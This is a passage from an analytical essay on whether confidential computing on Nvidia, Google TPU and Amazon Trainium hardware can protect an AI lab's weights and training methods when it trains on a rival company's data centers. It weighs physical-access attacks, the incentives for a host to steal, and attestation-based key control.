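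Nvidia's position is less clear. An Ars Technica report republished by Wombatech (2025) found that all three chip makers exclude physical attacks but do not say so prominently, and that they sometimes describe their protections confusingly. Yet Lee and colleagues understood Nvidia's design to protect against an attacker who controls all of the host's software and can tap the connections between chips. A lab that plans to rely on Nvidia's protections against a rival host would be wise to get the exclusions in writing.

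The attacks targeted Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether Nvidia's Vera processor, which replaces them in the Rubin racks, has a similar weakness.

### Does physical access defeat the purpose?

Attacks that require physical access are less of a worry for an ordinary cloud customer, since few criminals can walk into a data center. A lab training on a rival's machines lacks that protection, because the rival owns the building, employs the technicians and often controls the operating system beneath the lab's protected area. The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar argument in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), observing that physical access is the threat such enclaves are supposed to guard against.

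A host would also need to tamper with only a few machines. Every server in a training run holds the training code, so one compromised server could expose much of the lab's method. Exposing the weights would take a few more. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so three can hold a full copy of a 4-terabyte model. A run that lasts for months gives the host plenty of time to try.

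The other view is that confidential computing makes an easy theft difficult. On unprotected machines, an administrator with the right tools can read a tenant's memory remotely and might pass it off as troubleshooting. On protected machines, someone has to tamper with a server in person, someone has to write software to deceive the tenant's checks, and managers probably have to approve both. Each additional person involved might refuse to take part, tell others about the theft or change jobs.

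The chance that a theft is exposed depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each person independently has a 3 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 3 percent with one person and 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26 percent, with ten. By the rent calculation, a 22 percent chance of being caught would deter SpaceX from a theft worth $3 billion to it, if it stood to lose three months' rent and the expected damages. Under these assumptions, the theft would be worth the risk if it took one person but not if it took ten.

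Because tampering with a protected server is deliberate, a court would also be likely to treat it as willful misuse, which raises the damages.

The second view is more convincing for the hosts that labs use now, because all of them have a lot to lose and employ people who could report a theft. Confidential computing gives good protection against a technician acting alone and some protection against a theft ordered by management. It would do little if management wanted one secret enough to accept the risk. The lab would then need physical safeguards too, because encryption alone wouldn't show who had touched the machines. It could ask for cameras that its own staff can watch, seals on the servers, and an inspection of any offline server before it rejoins the run.

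### Which chips offer it

The chips that frontier labs rent differ widely in how much protection they offer.

| Chip | Protection | Suitability for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Up to eight GPUs, with unencrypted traffic between them | Poor |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Up to eight GPUs, with encrypted traffic | One server at a time; untested across many |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs | The best available; no published training results |
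| Google TPU 8t | None announced | None |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced in November 2026, not yet on sale | Inference and small-scale training |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon's Nitro System | Works at scale, but the tenant has to trust Amazon |

SpaceX's first Colossus site has a mix of chip generations, probably including Hopper, so Anthropic might not get full protection there even if both companies wanted it. Colossus II has newer machines, but many may be a type that Nvidia can't protect across a whole rack. Reflection rents GB300 rack systems there, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's older Grace processor. Nvidia introduced rack-wide protection only with Rubin, according to CRN Asia. The public terms of Anthropic's deal don't mention confidential computing.

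Google's cloud offers confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs, but not for training at this scale. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe protected virtual machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a GPU without Nvidia's fast link to other GPUs, and present them mainly as a way to run and fine-tune models. In Confidential Space, a related Google service, Intel can check the attestation instead of Google before anyone releases the keys, which would suit a lab that distrusts its host.

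Google's TPUs are further behind. Google announced its first confidential version, the TPU 8tx, on November 9, 2026. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it as "coming soon" and recommends it for confidential inference and small-scale training. Google doesn't describe the TPU 8t, its chip for training large models, as confidential. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the 8tx relies on an AMD processor that extends its own protected area to the TPUs. Google claims almost no loss of speed but has not published key security details. TechRadar also notes that, according to Google's documentation, customers can't currently attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. Anthropic therefore probably trains Claude on TPUs without this protection, unless Google has arranged something privately.

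Using AMD processors partly addresses the problem of a host vouching for its own chips. A lab that uses the 8tx in Google's data center would have AMD's signature for the main processor but would still rely on Google to vouch for the TPU. AMD has also said that Google's security experts examined its security firmware closely. But TEE.fail broke AMD's protected environments, among others.

### What Amazon and Google say about their own staff

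Amazon makes the broader promise. Its cloud division, AWS, says no operator has any way to access a customer's virtual server on the Nitro System or the data customers send to an AI chip. Customers get this protection by default, and Amazon has written the controls into its service terms, so a breach would also break the contract. Amazon has said the protection covers Trainium as well as Nvidia's GPUs, according to AWSInsider (2024). In late 2025, Amazon extended attestation to servers with GPUs and other AI chips, according to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of one of its talks.

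Google makes a similar promise for a narrower set of services. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes confidential computing as helping to isolate customers from Google's own administrative privileges, so the isolation depends on the customer using a protected environment. Google also applies the idea to its own products. *Private AI Compute* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini on TPUs for features on people's devices, and Google promises that even it can't see the user's data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this system also relies on AMD's technology to keep the host out of its memory.

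Outsiders have reviewed both companies' designs, but neither review shows whether a rival lab could safely train on their machines. Amazon hired NCC Group in late 2022 for an architecture review (Redford 2023, *Public Report*), which NCC Group says covered the design of Nitro's administrative tools and the processes behind them. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists seven claims that the reviewers supported "as a matter of design". The claims include that no employee can log in to the underlying machine, that Amazon logs every use of its administrative tools, and that the machines run only software Amazon has tested and signed. None of the seven concerns physical tampering or Trainium, and Amazon still decides which software to sign.

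An outside auditor also validated the initial design of Google's Private AI Compute, according to TechInformed. That system protects the users of Google's own model, not another lab's weights.

Amazon has since mathematically verified part of Nitro. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory, and a proof that this component keeps one virtual machine's data from everyone else. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, reports that the proof is 330,000 lines long and that a computer has checked it. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proof. For now it offers the component on servers with Graviton5, its general-purpose processor, and its announcement did not mention Trainium.

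The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, which is normal in such work. But Amazon designs the hardware, so a competing lab would have to trust Amazon on the point that worries it most. Wilson acknowledges in the slides that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protection | Every customer on Nitro servers | Customers who choose a confidential service |
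| Does it cover the company's own AI chips? | Yes, Trainium, by Amazon's account | Only the TPU 8tx, when it arrives, and Google's own services |
| Outside review | NCC Group, on design, 2022–2023 | An auditor, on the initial design of Private AI Compute |
| Who vouches for the hardware | Amazon | AMD for the processor, Google for the TPU |

A lab that trains on Trainium therefore has a stronger promise today than one that trains on TPUs, but it has no independent chip maker to rely on if Amazon's management breaks that promise.

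### Who already relies on it

No lab has publicly said that it trained a frontier model inside a trusted execution environment, but labs rarely describe how they secure their training systems. It would still be surprising if one had. Until Rubin reached volume production in mid-2026, the largest unit that Nvidia could protect was eight GPUs, and the largest models in the published training tests had about 43 billion weights.

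Companies use confidential computing to run models on machines that a competitor owns. Lugani and Narjala report that Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with their protections switched on, and on open-source host software that the two companies developed together. Apple and Google compete in phones and AI assistants, so this is the closest existing example of what Anthropic might ask of SpaceX. But Apple uses the machines for inference rather than training, and mainly wants to protect its users' requests.

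Google is in the opposite position when customers run Gemini in their own data centers, because Google's weights are then on someone else's machines. Some governments and banks can't send their data to an outside cloud, so Google offers them Gemini on premises. In April 2025 it announced that this version would use Nvidia Blackwell systems with confidential computing, which is meant to protect the customer's data and stop the customer from copying Gemini.

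Google is now extending the approach to its own chips. Vahdat (2026) wrote in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google has begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centers, and that nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs, use TPUs in some form. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers. It also reports that Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the approach lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' buildings. Oracle has said that it will offer TPUs on its cloud. If a lab rented an 8tx from Oracle, its host and chip maker would be different companies, as they are with Nvidia chips at SpaceX.

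Google evidently trusts confidential computing enough to send its best-known model to other people's premises. A tenant could fairly cite this when asking for the same protection in Google's data centers.

Google's risk is smaller, though. A bank that runs Gemini has physical access to the machines, but it probably lacks the skills to break into them, and it doesn't build competing models. The machines also hold only the finished model, not Google's training methods. A host that trains its own models has the skills and the motive to break in, and during a training run its machines hold the guest lab's training methods too.

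### The three questions

Confidential computing is the only one of the five safeguards that reduces how many people at the host can read a secret. On Nvidia's chips, it excludes everyone who can't tamper with the hardware. On Trainium, it excludes operators and technicians but not the company that designs the system. It isn't yet available to tenants on most TPUs. On all of these chips, the host still sees usage data and most telemetry.

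Confidential computing also gives the lab some independent evidence. If a bank's traders or a marketplace's buyers misuse a secret, the proof is usually in the bank's or marketplace's own records. With a key service outside the host's control, the lab keeps its own log of every machine that requested a key, when it did so and what software it reported. The log would show a server that dropped out of a run and returned an hour later, or one that failed its checks. It wouldn't expose a forged attestation that looked valid, so the lab would have to investigate unexplained absences even when every check had passed.

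If the lab does see something wrong, it can immediately refuse to release any more keys, without first persuading a court or a regulator. But withholding keys protects only what the host doesn't have yet, because the lab can't recall weights that someone has already copied. Acting on a mere suspicion is also expensive. Anthropic's rent of $3.1 billion a month means it would pay about $100 million for every day it kept SpaceX's machines idle while it investigated.
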